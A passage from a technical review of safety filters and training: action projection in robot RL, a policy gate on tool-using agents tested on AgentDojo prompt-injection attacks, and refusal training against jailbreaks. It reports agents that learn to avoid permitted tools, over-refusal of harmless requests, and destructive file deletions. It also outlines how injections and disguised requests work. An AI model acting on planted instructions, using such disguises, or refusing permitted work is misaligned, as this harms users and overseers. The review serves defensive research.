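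In *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*, Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025) call this action aliasing. They also prove that the best achievable return is the same whether the developer treats the filter as part of the environment or as part of the policy. But training often went better when they added a penalty proportional to the squared size of each correction. With A2C, a common reinforcement-learning method, the penalty raised returns significantly on two balancing tasks (a pendulum and a drone) and slightly on controlling a building's heating, but slightly lowered them on a navigation task.

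These results fit the explanation. In the balancing tasks, the best action often lies well inside the safe set, and the penalty moves the policy's proposals back to where differences between them matter. In the navigation task, the best route runs close to the obstacles, so a penalty helps less. The comparison is biased towards the penalty, because Markgraf and colleagues report the best of four penalty weights for each task, and on the pendulum a large weight could make performance much worse. Still, training a policy to propose safe actions can make it more useful even when the filter already ensures compliance.

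### Does the policy have to train with the filter?

In the theorem, training drops the safety term but keeps the filter. A developer could go further by training the policy on the task alone and adding the filter only afterward. A perfect filter would still prevent every violation, but the policy would have learned to act in a world where the robot carries out everything the policy proposes.

Zhang and colleagues tested this on a simulated car that had to circle quickly without crossing the walls. Training through the filter gave an average return of 19.2, and every episode was safe. When the policy received the filter only after training, the average return was 9.0, although results varied widely between the three training runs, and 98.4% of episodes were safe. In FAITH the filter learns from data collected while the policy trains, and Zhang and colleagues suspect that the extra unsafe proposals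 made the filter harder to train. A new policy trained behind a finished filter reached 18.5, so a developer can reuse one filter for several policies.

*Turning Safety into Competence* provides evidence from a contest between two four-legged robots. In the symmetric game, each robot tries to reach the other's end of a small field first. In the asymmetric game, one attacks and the other defends. A robot loses at once if it falls, leaves the field or causes a collision. One policy trained behind a learned filter with no safety term. Four others trained without the filter but with some pressure to comply, and the researchers tested each of these both with and without the filter. In the table, arrows show the change when they added it:

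| Training | Wins, symmetric | Safe games, symmetric | Wins, asymmetric | Safe games, asymmetric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behind the filter, no safety term | 76.5% | 90.0% | 77.5% | 87.9% |
| Episode ends at a violation | 56.0 → 51.3% | 84.2 → 87.6% | 68.1 → 46.0% | 69.7 → 69.1% |
| Fixed penalty | 52.8 → 53.5% | 75.9 → 89.2% | 51.4 → 41.6% | 68.9 → 76.6% |
| Limit on violations | 37.6 → 40.5% | 65.3 → 84.3% | 22.3 → 30.6% | 46.9 → 71.4% |
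| Adaptive penalty | 37.2 → 44.6% | 69.1 → 91.5% | 63.0 → 49.5% | 67.6 → 75.7% |

The filter usually made the four policies safer, but it did not much improve their play in the symmetric game, and it lowered three of their win rates in the asymmetric game. According to the paper, these policies kept proposing unsafe actions, so the filter often interrupted them. The policy trained behind the filter won far more games, although its reward did not depend on compliance. This is the strongest experimental support for skipping compliance training, but the comparison did not include a policy trained with both the filter and a penalty.

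The paper also extends the theorem to games. If both players train behind perfect filters and reach an equilibrium, neither can gain by switching to another safe strategy. The result does not cover an opponent who ignores safety. The symmetric tournament included unfiltered opponents, and the strongest of these had a win rate 11 percentage points above its loss rate against the filter-trained policy, compared with 54 to 75 points against the others.

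Adding the filter after training sometimes works as well. Findeisen, Hirt and colleagues (2026), in *Enforcing Ellipsoidal Constraints in Neural Networks with a Polynomial Safety Layer*, trained a simulated drone to fly through narrow mazes by imitating a controller that had the map. Their filter limits the drone's acceleration to an ellipse of safe values. It starts at the centre of the ellipse and moves towards the network's output in ten steps, none of which leaves the ellipse. Each step uses ordinary network operations, so the network can be trained with the correction included.

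The table shows how many of 108 flights reached the goal. The only wall contacts were in six of the flights marked with an asterisk; the other unsuccessful flights ran out of time.

| Training examples | Trained with filter, filter on | Trained with filter, filter off | Trained without filter, filter on | Trained without filter, filter off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 102 | 78* | 60 | 90 |
| 20,000 | 90 | 54 | 102 | 90 |
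| About 83,000 | 96 | 72 | 102 | 102 |

With the fewest examples, training with the filter gave 102 arrivals, compared with 60 when the filter was added later. In one of those mazes, the filter added later stopped the drone before a bend. The drone's surroundings then stayed the same, so the network repeated the same output and the filter kept reducing it to zero. With more examples, adding the filter later gave more arrivals than training with it.

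The reversal is weaker evidence than it looks. Each network flew from six starting positions in each maze, and every count in the table is a multiple of six, which suggests that all six flights usually ended the same way. If so, the 108 flights are closer to 18 independent tests. Counted that way, training with the filter was ahead 17 to 10 with the smallest set, but behind 15 to 17 and 16 to 17 with the two larger sets.

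The drone's training also differed from that of the car and the four-legged robots. The drone imitated a controller that had to obey the same limits as the filter, so even the network trained without the filter learned from compliant examples. This may explain why that network coped with a filter added later, once it had enough of these examples. The study therefore provides little evidence about adding a filter to a policy that has learned only the task.

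### Where the argument stops

The theorem assumes that the filter correctly predicts what each action will do. *Safety Filtering While Training* reports that its model's one-step predictions for a real drone were off by as much as 0.127. Because there were many outliers, the paper sets the filter's error bound at 0.052, the average plus three standard deviations, so the guarantee did not cover the largest errors. Findeisen and colleagues' guarantee likewise applies only to motion without disturbances. In their simulations, gusts pushed some drones out of the safe region even though every acceleration satisfied the filter.

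The filter also needs an accurate estimate of the robot's position. In the maze experiments, the network detected the walls through LiDAR, a laser sensor that measures distances, while the filter relied on a map and the drone's measured position and velocity. If the measured position were wrong, the filter would enforce its limits in the wrong place. A network trained to comply might still detect the wall and turn away. It would lose that advantage if it used the same faulty sensor as the filter, so training for compliance is not automatically a good backup.

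Speed is less of an obstacle than it used to be. Findeisen and colleagues' network and filter together took 22 microseconds per command on a laptop processor, and the drone needed a new command only every 100 milliseconds. FAITH's filter is a trained network, which was 18 times faster than searching through 1,025 possible actions. But the network only approximates the perfect filter, so it has no formal guarantee. Findeisen and colleagues keep a guarantee by restricting the shape of the safe region, which can rule out harmless actions. Their filter still corrected about two fifths of the proposals from networks trained on the full dataset.

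Sometimes no safe correction exists, for instance after someone pushes a robot towards a person. The theorem excludes such cases by assuming that the robot starts in the safe set. Zhang and colleagues handle them by training their filter to choose the action a that minimises

‖a − a_proposed‖² + λ · max(0, Q(s, a) + δ)

Here Q is the worst future harm the filter predicts after the action, with positive values meaning a violation, and δ is a safety margin. If some actions are safe, a large λ makes the filter choose a safe action close to the proposal. If none is safe, a large λ makes it choose an action whose predicted harm is close to the lowest possible. With exact minimisation, the gap is at most D²/λ, where D is the greatest distance between any two actions.

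Zhang and colleagues tested this on a simulated humanoid robot that had to keep its whole body out of a protected area. When it only had to walk, the robot stayed out in 99.95% of trials and kept 97% of the return it earned without a filter. When it was pushed at the start, it stayed out in 85% of trials, compared with 22% for an unfiltered policy, although some pushes may have made a violation unavoidable. It often stayed out by falling away from the area, which the rule allowed, and its return dropped from 123 to 80. A real humanoid also fell away from a set of boxes after a strong push, but the researchers did not measure how reliably it did so.

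## Tool-using agents trained on the verdicts of a policy gate

A gate on a software agent's tool calls cannot replace a forbidden action with a similar safe one, as a robot's filter can. An agent that keeps making forbidden calls therefore wastes its steps and may never finish the task. In a preprint published in October 2026, Yu, a company researcher, reports results for agents with and without training on a gate's verdicts, each tested with the gate on and off.

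### Prompt injection in simulated workplaces

The tests come from *AgentDojo* (2024), a benchmark with 97 everyday tasks and 629 security tests for prompt injection, an attack that plants instructions in text the agent reads. Each security test combines a user's task with an attacker's goal. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) gives the examples of a user who wants the agent to summarise unread emails and forward the summary to a team leader, and an attacker who wants it to send calendar entries to an outside server. The attacker's text appears where such text normally would, such as in the body of an email. After each run, ordinary code inspects the simulated accounts to check whether the agent completed the user's task and whether it carried out the attacker's goal.

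Yu used the banking and travel domains and a third, workspace, which covers email, calendars and files. For testing, Yu set aside 23 of the 76 user tasks and paired each with every attacker goal in its domain, which gave 255 test cases. Some of these exceeded the model's length limit, leaving about 240. The attacker goals were the same in training and testing, so the main results measure how the agent handles new user requests under familiar attacks.

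### How the gate judges a call

AgentDojo has no written policy, so Yu wrote a one-page security policy for each domain. A language model translated the sentences of each policy into rules, and a program checked the rules for faults. *NOMOS* (2026), the companion paper on this translation, reports that the finished gate checks each call in microseconds without a language model.

Each rule covers certain tools and depends on a condition that code can check. Before each call, the gate records what the user wrote in the conversation separately from what the tools returned. It therefore allows a payment to Anna Weber but treats the fraudster's account number, which appears only in the letter, as an unknown recipient.

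The banking rule in the experiments allows payments to anyone the account holder has named, and also to anyone listed as a sender or recipient in the account's past transactions. Other checks are cruder. For example, to decide whether the user asked for a new calendar event, the gate mostly looks for one of twelve words, such as "schedule" or "change", anywhere in the user's messages. Some attacks therefore pass the gate. The agent could pay a fraudster who is already in the account history, or add an attacker's calendar event when the user had asked to change something else. The violation rates below don't count such calls.

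### Turning verdicts into examples

Yu started with Qwen3-8B, an open model, and had it attempt each training case four times, both with and without planted instructions. The gate blocked nothing during these 2,351 trajectories. Yu replayed them through the gate afterwards and marked every call it would have blocked.

Training had two stages. The first fine-tuned the model on 158 accepted trajectories, in which it had completed the user's task without making a call that the gate would refuse. The second used DPO on 113 pairs, each with an accepted and a rejected trajectory for the same task. The rejected trajectory ended at the first refused call. In the landlord example, the rejected trajectory would show the assistant opening the letter and paying the fraudster, and the accepted one would show the assistant paying Anna Weber. The second stage also continued training the model to reproduce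 the accepted trajectories.

Neither stage used AgentDojo's record of which attacks had succeeded.

### Results with the gate on and off

The table covers test cases with planted instructions. A trajectory counts as violating if it contains at least one call that the gate would refuse, so when the gate is on, the row for violating trajectories gives the intervention rate.

| | Base model, gate off | Base model, gate on | Trained model, gate off | Trained model, gate on |
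|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violating trajectories | 37.2% | 39.2% (calls blocked) | 10.3% | 8.8% (calls blocked) |
| Successful attacks | 12.4% | 0% | 0.5% | 0% |
| User tasks completed | 35.5% | 32.2% | 39.9% | 36.0% |

The trained model's results with the gate off are averages over three training runs. Yu tested the model from only one of these runs with the gate on. With the gate off, that model had violations in 9.2% of trajectories.

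With the gate on, no violations take effect, by construction, so the trained model retained (37.2 − 10.3) / (37.2 − 0), or about 72%, of the reduction. In the run tested both ways, it retained 75%. If we count successful attacks instead of policy violations, the trained model retained 96%.

The gate alone stopped every attack on the base model, but the share of completed tasks fell from 35.5% to 32.2%. Most of that loss was in travel, where completion fell from 33.3% to 19.0%. After training, the gate intervened in 78% fewer trajectories.

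Training had a similar effect on compliance in a smaller model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct. With the gate off, violating trajectories fell from 37.3% to 10.2% and successful attacks from 12.5% to none. But the model also completed fewer tasks, 38.0% compared with 48.6% before training.

### Which rejected examples taught the policy

The trained model might have improved simply because it had practised on successful trajectories or because preference training makes agents more careful in general. Yu therefore trained several other versions. Those trained on pairs started from the same fine-tuned model and used the same pool of accepted trajectories, but Yu chose the rejected ones differently. All these results are with the gate off:

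| Training | Rejected examples with a violation | Violating trajectories | Successful attacks | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | – | 37.2% | 12.4% | 35.5% |
| Accepted examples only | – | 28.8% | 5.5% | 40.2% |
| Pairs with violation-free failures | 0% | 31.9% | 6.5% | 41.0% |
| Pairs with any failures | 55% | 20.2% | 1.2% | 45.1% |
| Pairs with successful attacks | 54% | 22.0% | 0.4% | 40.2% |
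| Pairs with calls the gate refused | 100% | 10.3% | 0.5% | 39.9% |

Preference training did not improve compliance beyond the first stage when the rejected examples were failures without violations. The trained model committed fewer violations when more of the rejected examples contained one. The number of pairs does not explain this, because when Yu cut the gate-labelled set from 113 pairs to 73, to match the size of the violation-free set, the violation rate was 6.2%. Training on only 28 gate-labelled pairs still lowered the rate, to 17.3%.

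Using the gate only to select training examples helped much less. A version trained on all successful trajectories, whether or not the gate approved them, had violations in 30.8% of trajectories, two points more than the version trained only on approved ones. The gate had little to filter out, because only 71 of the 570 successful training trajectories contained a call that it would have refused.

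The comparison with attack labels is less clear. Policy labels and attack labels select different trajectories, because an attack can succeed without breaking an encoded rule, for example by paying someone in the account history, and an agent can make a forbidden call even though the attack then fails. Training on policy labels leads to a lower violation rate (10.3% against 22.0%), but this advantage appears only when the gate that chose the training pairs also counts the violations. AgentDojo's independent record of successful attacks confirms that the model became much harder to attack, but shows practically no difference between the two versions.

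Choosing trajectories with violations clearly mattered, and ending each rejected example at the refused call may also have helped. When Yu cut the same rejected trajectories at a random turn instead, violations rose from 9.2% to 16.9%. But Yu trained each version only once, and the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from 0 to 17 points, calculated on the cases that every version completed without an error.

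For a bank that plans to keep its gate, the results with the gate on are more relevant. In that setting, the version trained on gate-refused calls completed 36.0% of tasks, compared with 37.8% for the version trained only on accepted examples and 39.5% for the one trained with violation-free failures. These are single runs on 23 user tasks, so the differences could be chance, but there is no sign that teaching the agent the policy made it more useful behind the gate than simpler training did. The gate did intervene much less often, in 8.8% of trajectories compared with 29.1% and 31.8% for the other two versions, respectively.

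### A new attack template and an unfamiliar domain

All the attacks used in training presented the attacker's goal in the same wording. When Yu tested the agent with a different attack template, training still reduced violating trajectories from 37.7% to 11.0% and successful attacks from 14.3% to 1.2%. Violating trajectories fell only to 33.2% in the version trained with violation-free failures, so memorising the old wording cannot explain the result.

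In a harder test, Yu trained an agent on banking and travel and tested it on workspace, which has its own tasks, attackers' goals and rules. The share of trajectories with violations fell from 34.8% to 16.7%, close to the 14.1% when training included workspace. The agent also completed more tasks, 42.9% compared with 34.8%.

Yu interprets this as the transfer of a general habit of not acting on targets the user has not named. The improvement came mainly from two tools that workspace shares with travel. Trajectories with a forbidden calendar event fell from 22.6% to 8.3%, and those with a forbidden email fell from 16.1% to zero. Results were mixed for the tools found only in workspace, where forbidden file deletions rose from 3.9% to 8.3%. An agent that had only learned in travel to avoid the calendar and email tools would produce much the same pattern. Yu had also written the workspace policy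 knowing the attackers' goals, so the gate was not new to that domain.

### Permitted calls that disappeared

Some user tasks require the agent to change something, such as making a payment or adding a calendar event. Across all three domains, the base model completed 21.5% of these and the trained model 21.1%, which suggests that training cost nothing. The results by domain, from one training run, are very different:

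| | Base model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Banking | 25.0% | 25.0% |
| Travel | 64.3% | 0.0% |
| Workspace | 12.9% | 23.7% |

Only two of the travel test tasks required a change, and Yu ran each with seven attacker goals, so 64.3% is 9 of 14 cases. Both tasks required creating a calendar event, which the trained agent never did. Its violations in travel also fell to zero, so this is avoidance.

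Payments show a similar decline, but part of it may be an improvement. Per 100 banking trajectories, the base model made 24.4 payments that the gate would have allowed, and the trained model made 2.2. The base model's figure includes payments that an attacker had requested to people in the account history, and the trained model completed as many banking tasks as the base model.

To distinguish avoidance from learning the rule, Yu collected 41 situations from training tasks in which the agent could use a tool in either a permitted or a forbidden way. The agent then produced its next turn. The table converts Yu's percentages to counts:

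| | Permitted call | Forbidden call | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, base | 8 | 23 | 10 |
| Qwen3-8B, violation-free failures | 9 | 18 | 14 |
| Qwen3-8B, gate-refused calls | 10 | 0 | 31 |
| Qwen3-4B, base | 6 | 8 | 27 |
| Qwen3-4B, gate-refused calls | 10 | 0 | 31 |

Both trained agents stopped making forbidden calls and made slightly more permitted ones, but the larger agent mostly made no call where it had previously made its 23 forbidden ones. Its ten permitted calls were all payments or emails, and it never booked a hotel or created a calendar event. It seems to have learned when it may pay or send an email, but to avoid the other two tools altogether. Memorisation might have helped the larger agent, since 13 of the 41 situations also appeared in its rejected training examples. None appeared in the smaller agent's rejected examples.

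AgentDojo may also make it too easy for an agent to ignore instructions from third parties. *StepGuard* (2026) describes a newer benchmark, AgentDyn, that includes helpful third-party instructions, so an agent that had learned to disregard everything in letters and emails would do badly on it.

A second experiment used the airline part of τ²-bench, the customer-service benchmark on which Bhat and colleagues tested interwhen. A simulated customer asks for help with flights, and the agent may change a booking only under certain conditions. The base model made 3.2 changes per conversation, 88.5% of which broke a rule, and passed 21.7% of the test tasks. After fine-tuning on accepted conversations, the agent made 0.78 changes per conversation, 46.8% of which broke a rule, and passed 40.0% of the tasks, though its training data had included some of the test tasks.

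When Yu then added preference training, the agent made no changes to bookings in 60 conversations. It therefore broke no rules on changes, and it still passed 31.7% of the tasks, presumably because some requests are best handled by leaving the booking alone. By those two measures, the agent looks better than the base model even though it never changed a booking.

### Examples of permitted use, and errors in the gate

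Preference pairs can be consistent with both the real rule and a cruder one, such as never paying anyone. To learn the difference, the agent needs examples of both permitted and forbidden uses of the same tool.

Yu counted how often each tool was used legitimately in the compliant trajectories from 3,345 training runs. The payment tool had no legitimate uses, and the trained agent nearly stopped using it. But the agent also stopped creating calendar events in travel tasks, even though the compliant trajectories included 25 legitimate examples. It created files almost as often as before, but no rule covered that tool, so this does not show that permitted examples prevent avoidance. Yu also tried capping each tool's rejected examples at twice the number of its legitimate uses. Overall task completion rose to 43.9%, and 11.0% of trajectories contained violations, but the agent still solved none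 of the travel tasks that required a change. Examples of permitted use therefore seem necessary but not sufficient to prevent an agent from avoiding a tool.

Another problem in the airline experiment was that the gate's verdicts added almost nothing when selecting accepted examples. The success check compares the final database with the expected one, so an agent that makes a forbidden change usually fails the task as well. Only 11 of 341 successful training conversations broke a rule. The rejected examples also contained many booking changes, which many customers need.

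The gate can also remove permitted examples by mistake. In one banking training task, the agent has to pay a bill whose account number appears only on the bill, so the gate blocks a payment that the user wants. All the successful payments in Yu's training runs came from this task, so the error left the agent with no accepted examples of a payment.

Yu recommends a check that can find such errors before training. The developer replays the base model's trajectories through the gate and looks for refused calls that the user's task required. The check found problems in five tasks across the training and test sets. One user had asked the agent to "add an event", but "add" was not among the gate's twelve words. With the gate on, the base model succeeded in 3 of 14 cases on travel tasks that required a change, down from 9, partly because of this error. Three workspace tasks failed because the user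 had not spelled out a detail such as the title of an event. Of the 71 successful training trajectories that the gate marked as violations, 26 were legitimate requests of this kind.

Yu trained with the faulty rules anyway, so we don't know how much avoidance a corrected gate would have prevented. The check also detects only wrong refusals, so a developer needs a separate measure, such as AgentDojo's record of successful attacks, to find forbidden calls that the gate wrongly allows.

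### Rules about the order of tool calls

*AgentLTL* (Elkoussy and Perez, 2026) also uses the same rules for a gate and a training reward. The rules describe how a task should proceed, such as requiring a citation after every search. The compliance score is the weighted share of rules that a finished trajectory satisfies, so it can rise even if most trajectories still break some rule.

A gate can refuse a call that comes too early, but it cannot enforce a rule such as "a citation must follow" while the agent is still working, because the citation might be the next call. The violation is clear only once the agent has finished, but a training reward can still penalise it then.

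Elkoussy and Perez tested the gate on seven untrained models. A version that blocked a call and gave a warning raised the compliance scores of five of them, in one case from 0.79 to 0.96. The agent could override this gate by immediately repeating the same call. A stricter version ended the run after repeated violations, which left the agent no chance to recover. Three of the seven models had a lower compliance score with this version than with the warning gate or with no gate.

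They then trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct and compared it with its base model, apparently with no gate in either case. On 360 tasks, the average compliance score rose from 0.56 to 0.78 and the share of correct answers from 13% to 57%. The improvement carried over to tools with unfamiliar names. They did not test the trained model with the gate, so the retained share cannot be calculated. The reward also included correct answers and similarity to a reference solution, and the tools only did simple arithmetic. On one type of task with nested loops, the trained model solved one of seven cases, while the base model had solved six.

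### Penalties without a gate

*RLVP* (Li and Shi, 2026) uses rules only to set rewards. The checker never blocks an action, so every result shows how the agent behaves without a filter. The paper uses a form of reinforcement learning in which the agent attempts the same task several times and training favours the attempts that score above the group's average. If every attempt fails, all the scores are equal and the agent learns nothing from them. A penalty for forbidden actions gives the failed attempts different scores if only some of them break the rules. For example, an agent that fails to fix a bug can still learn not to delete the user's files.

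Li and Shi trained Qwen3-4B on TerminalBench, in which an agent types commands into a real computer system. When the reward depended only on success, the agent committed 3.71 violations per episode, such as destructive file deletions. When the reward also penalized violations and credited compliance, it committed 0.66. It also took about 13 productive actions per episode instead of 4, so it had not become passive. Training thus removed about 82% of the violations, which would be the retained share if a gate would have stopped all of them, but Li and Shi did not run a gate. Both agents solved only about a tenth of the tasks, so the experiment provides little evidence on whether compliance would make a more capable agent less useful.

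Li and Shi found the same kind of avoidance as Yu and call it the inaction trap. When they trained a model to prove theorems with penalties for errors and no reward for success, its success rate fell to practically zero in all three training runs, because it could avoid errors by attempting nothing. Rewarding success did not always prevent this. On the airline tasks of τ-bench, the predecessor of τ²-bench, they penalised breaches of general rules such as asking for confirmation before a risky call, and the agent soon stopped making risky calls.

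They avoided this collapse by choosing rules that were part of the task, such as looking up a reservation before changing it, by giving the agent credit for following them, and by phasing out the penalties and credits early in training. Even then, the agent did no better on average than one trained on task success alone. The rules could identify forbidden changes, but not which of the permitted changes the customer wanted.

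## Refusing harmful requests: safety rules in the prompt or in the weights

Yu's gate could check a payment by comparing names, but whether an answer would help someone commit a crime depends on the answer's meaning. Developers therefore usually have another language model judge it, and attackers make that harder by hiding what they want. A jailbreak is a harmful request disguised to get past a model's safety training, for example as dialogue for a screenplay. Models can also refuse harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. This error, called over-refusal, is the chatbot equivalent of the avoidance that Yu found in agents.

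A developer can deal with harmful requests at inference by putting safety rules in the prompt, or by having a model check each answer before the user sees it, as companies do with the classifiers around their deployed models. The developer can also train the model to refuse without either. Unlike an output check, rules in a prompt can't block an answer that breaks them, but a developer can remove either one after training and measure how often the model still refuses.

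### Showing the rules only while making the training data

In December 2024, Guan, Joglekar and colleagues at OpenAI published *Deliberative Alignment*, which describes a way to train reasoning models, which write out their thinking before they answer. A model first receives a request with the relevant safety rules, then writes reasoning that refers to the rules, followed by an answer. A second model, which also has the rules, grades these examples, and the developer keeps the good ones. The developer then removes the rules from the prompts and trains the model on the requests, reasoning and answers.

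Write S for the rules, x for the request, z for the reasoning and y for the answer. The examples come from the distribution

p(z, y | S, x)

but training increases

log p(z, y | x)

The second expression omits the rules, so the model has to learn to recall them. A later stage of reinforcement learning rewards answers that are approved by a judge that can see the rules. The finished model no longer needs the rules in its prompt, which saves space and computation, but it still writes out its safety reasoning every time.

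### Removing a guideline that the model wrote itself

*Self-Guided Adaptive Safety Alignment* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) compared putting safety rules in the prompt with training them into the weights, using the same models. The preprint first appeared in November 2025, and the figures here come from a later revision.

Qwen3 models were each given a few harmful and harmless examples of a type of jailbreak and asked to write a guideline for telling them apart. The model tried its guideline on practice prompts, looked at up to eight harmful requests it had answered and eight harmless ones it had refused, and rewrote the guideline. After four rounds, it kept the version that scored best on a separate practice set.

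The guideline could then go into the prompt of the untrained model or help produce training data. To produce the data, the model answered practice prompts with the guideline included. An automatic check kept only refusals of harmful requests and answers to harmless ones, and the model learned to give those responses without the guideline.

The table shows results on WildJailbreak, a collection of jailbreaks and harmless look-alikes. Each pair of figures gives the share of harmful requests handled safely, followed by the share of harmless requests that the model did not refuse:

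| | 8-billion-parameter model | 14-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained, no guideline | 48.6% / 96.7% | 52.4% / 96.2% |
| Untrained, short standard safety prompt | 85.7% / 96.2% | 87.1% / 93.3% |
| Untrained, own guideline in the prompt | 95.7% / 96.2% | 92.4% / 96.2% |
| Fine-tuned, no guideline | 90.0% / 83.3% | 94.3% / 80.9% |

The overall score is the average of the two shares and ranges from 0 to 1. Without a guideline, fine-tuning raised it by 0.141 for the smaller model and 0.133 for the larger one. Putting the guideline in the untrained model's prompt raised it by 0.234 and 0.200, respectively.

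Nearly all of the difference between fine-tuning and the guideline is in usefulness. Fine-tuning reduced unsafe answers 88% as much as the guideline did in the smaller model, and slightly more than the guideline did in the larger one. But the fine-tuned larger model refused about a fifth of the harmless requests, compared with 4% with the guideline in its prompt. On this test, even the short safety prompt, which needed no training or tailored guideline, scored better overall than fine-tuning.

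The trained models did better on an unfamiliar type of jailbreak. MaliciousEducator disguises harmful requests as educational ones, and the models had trained only on data derived from WildJailbreak. After training, the larger model handled 86.7% of the harmful requests safely, up from 2.2%. Without training, it reached 88.9% when given a guideline written for MaliciousEducator, but only 55.6% with the short safety prompt. The trained model refused none of the harmless requests in this set. The set is small, though, since most scores are multiples of 1/45, which suggests about 45 prompts of each kind.

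These scores depend on GPT-4o, which judged every response that was not an explicit refusal. When people rated the fine-tuned models' WildJailbreak responses, their scores differed from the automatic ones by 0.069 on average. That is about half the gain from fine-tuning, but the ranking stayed the same.

A model also has to be capable enough to write a good guideline for itself. The smallest model, with 4 billion parameters, scored 0.776 on WildJailbreak with its own guideline and 0.928 with the one written by the 8-billion-parameter model. Its own guideline treated a clearly fictional setting as a reason to answer, which many jailbreaks rely on.

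Wang and colleagues do not report how the fine-tuned models behave with the guideline back in the prompt, so we can't calculate a retained share or tell whether the guideline would have fixed the over-refusal.

### Why more training led to more refusals

The main fine-tuned models learned from 200 harmful and 200 harmless examples. When Wang and colleagues varied this number, the share of harmful requests handled safely rose with every increase, from 62.9% to 98.1% in the smaller model and from 67.1% to 99.0% in the larger one. But beyond 150 to 200 examples of each kind, the models began to refuse many more harmless requests. The overall score was highest with 200 of each for the smaller model and 150 of each for the larger one.

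One explanation for this is that refusals are nearly identical, so every harmful example strengthens the same opening words, such as "I'm sorry, but I can't", whereas each harmless example teaches a different response. The model may then learn to refuse anything that looks like a jailbreak. An excess of harmful examples cannot be the cause, because there were always as many harmless ones.

Wang and colleagues did not test this explanation, but one of their examples fits it. A user asked for a farewell scene between two fantasy characters and stressed that their embrace was consensual. The fine-tuned model's reasoning concluded that it should write the scene, but its answer was a refusal. A further stage of preference training fixed this case, but across the whole test it reduced refusals of harmless requests by only one percentage point.

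XSTest, a common test of over-refusal, can easily miss this problem. It includes harmless questions with alarming words, such as how to kill time at an airport. The fine-tuned models still answered 95.6% and 98.8% of these, only slightly fewer than before training. Training had made them more likely to refuse requests that involve elaborate scenarios, which XSTest hardly covers.

### Attacks that adapt to the trained model

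WildJailbreak is a fixed list of prompts, whereas a real attacker can keep changing a request until it works. Wang and colleagues simulated this with two automatic attacks that had about 12 tries at each of 100 harmful goals. The table shows how often they succeeded:

| | Smaller model, first attack | Smaller model, second attack | Larger model, first attack | Larger model, second attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
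| Untrained | 76% | 84% | 54% | 82% |
| Fine-tuned | 51% | 58% | 28% | 58% |
| Fine-tuned, then preference training | 46% | 65% | 51% | 64% |

The attacks succeeded 28% to 58% of the time even against the better of the trained versions in each column. Preference training, which had barely changed the WildJailbreak scores, undid most of the benefit in one case. The untrained models did not have the guideline in their prompts during these attacks, so the experiment can't show whether written rules would have worked better.

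### Drafting an answer and then checking it

A disguised harmful request can be hard to recognise, but its purpose is usually clear from an answer to it. In *Reasoned Safety Alignment*, Cao, Xu and colleagues (2026) use this in a training method called ReSA. The trained model first writes a one-to-five-sentence summary of the answer it would give. It then checks the summary against safety policies and either answers or refuses. The user sees only that answer or refusal.

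The training set contains about 80,000 examples. A model without safety training answered the harmful requests, and another model summarised each answer. A third model saw the relevant policy and explained how the summary violated it. As in deliberative alignment, the trained model never receives the policy itself.

Cao and colleagues conclude from their experiments that inference-time strategies alone are insufficient. Part of the evidence is a comparison with Llama Guard, a model that reads a request and its answer and classifies the answer as safe or unsafe. They added it as a filter to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and trained the same base model with ReSA. The table shows the average share of safe responses to 313 harmful requests, sent both plainly and with seven types of attack. The columns use different judges:

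| | Judge: Llama Guard | Judge: HarmBench classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 50.1% | 65.3% |
| Base model with Llama Guard as filter | 78.1% | 87.1% |
| ReSA, fine-tuning | 90.5% | 95.8% |
| ReSA, reinforcement learning | 99.3% | 99.6% |

In the first column, Llama Guard is both the filter and the judge, yet it judges 22% of the filtered system's responses unsafe. The filter reads the disguised request, as it would in real use, while the judge reads the plain request behind it. Llama Guard could therefore recognise every unsafe response that got through when the disguise was removed. This supports the idea behind ReSA, but it also suggests that a guard could read a plain summary of the answer instead, which would need no training. The comparison doesn't include such a guard.

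On four of the eight types of request, replacing Llama Guard with gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, a newer and larger model with a written policy in its prompt, raised the share of safe responses from 78.9% to 88.3%. This closed about half of the gap to fine-tuned ReSA, which reached 96.3% on the same requests.

The rest of the evidence comes from prompting. With a prompt that puts safety above helpfulness, GPT-4.1's share of safe responses to two types of attack rose from 43.0% to 78.8%. DeepSeek-V3's rose from 35.3% to 80.0%, but its refusals of harmless requests also rose, from 7% to about 19%. Fine-tuned ReSA reached 93.3% safe responses. Cao and colleagues argue that prompted models fail because they don't know the safety policies well enough, but the prompts in these tests didn't contain the policies. The prompted models also weren't the ones fine-tuned with ReSA. A fairer test would give the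 untrained Llama model the policies and tell it to draft and check an answer, but the paper reports no such result. The experiments show only that training beat these particular guards and prompts.

They also trained a model on the same set of requests with their own version of deliberative alignment, in which the model checks the request instead of a draft answer. Its responses to the two attacks were safe 90.0% of the time, compared with 50.0% for the base model without this training. Most of the improvement therefore came from training the model to reason about safety, and drafting an answer first added about three percentage points.

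### How much data the habit needs

ReSA can work with far fewer than 80,000 examples. Cao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on random subsets and measured its responses to plain requests and three types of attack:

| Training examples | Safe responses | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49% | 93% |
| 100 | 88% | 87% |
| 500 | 89% | 91% |
| 1,000 | 92% | 90% |
| 5,000 | 92% | 95% |
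| 80,000 | 94% | 94% |

The paper describes the result with 500 examples as comparable to that of the full set, but unsafe responses were almost twice as common, at 11% with 500 examples and 6% with 80,000. The first 100 examples had most of the effect, so the model probably learned a new procedure from them more than new facts about what is harmful. After training on 262,000 ordinary examples, which contained safe responses but no drafting or checking, only 74% of the model's responses were safe.

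The largest training sets caused the fewest refusals of harmless requests, the opposite of what Wang and colleagues found. ReSA's full set has about 45,000 harmless examples and 35,000 harmful ones, and each harmless example explains why the planned answer breaks no policy. More safety training therefore doesn't have to make a model refuse more, but the two experiments differ in too many ways to tell which feature of the data matters.

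### The check that ReSA keeps

A ReSA model needs no guard, but it still performs a check, which takes time. On mathematics problems, the average response grew from 550 to 911 tokens, and the test took 77 seconds instead of 58. Adding 1,000 ordinary conversations to the training data taught the model to skip the check for normal questions, which cut the time to 62 seconds. On harmful requests, ReSA was faster than the base model because refusals are short.

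The check must also be hidden, because its summary of a harmful answer can itself be harmful. Cao and colleagues suggest that providers remove the check with a simple program, which brings back a small filter at inference. Their reinforcement-learning version avoids the problem by also rewarding safe summaries.

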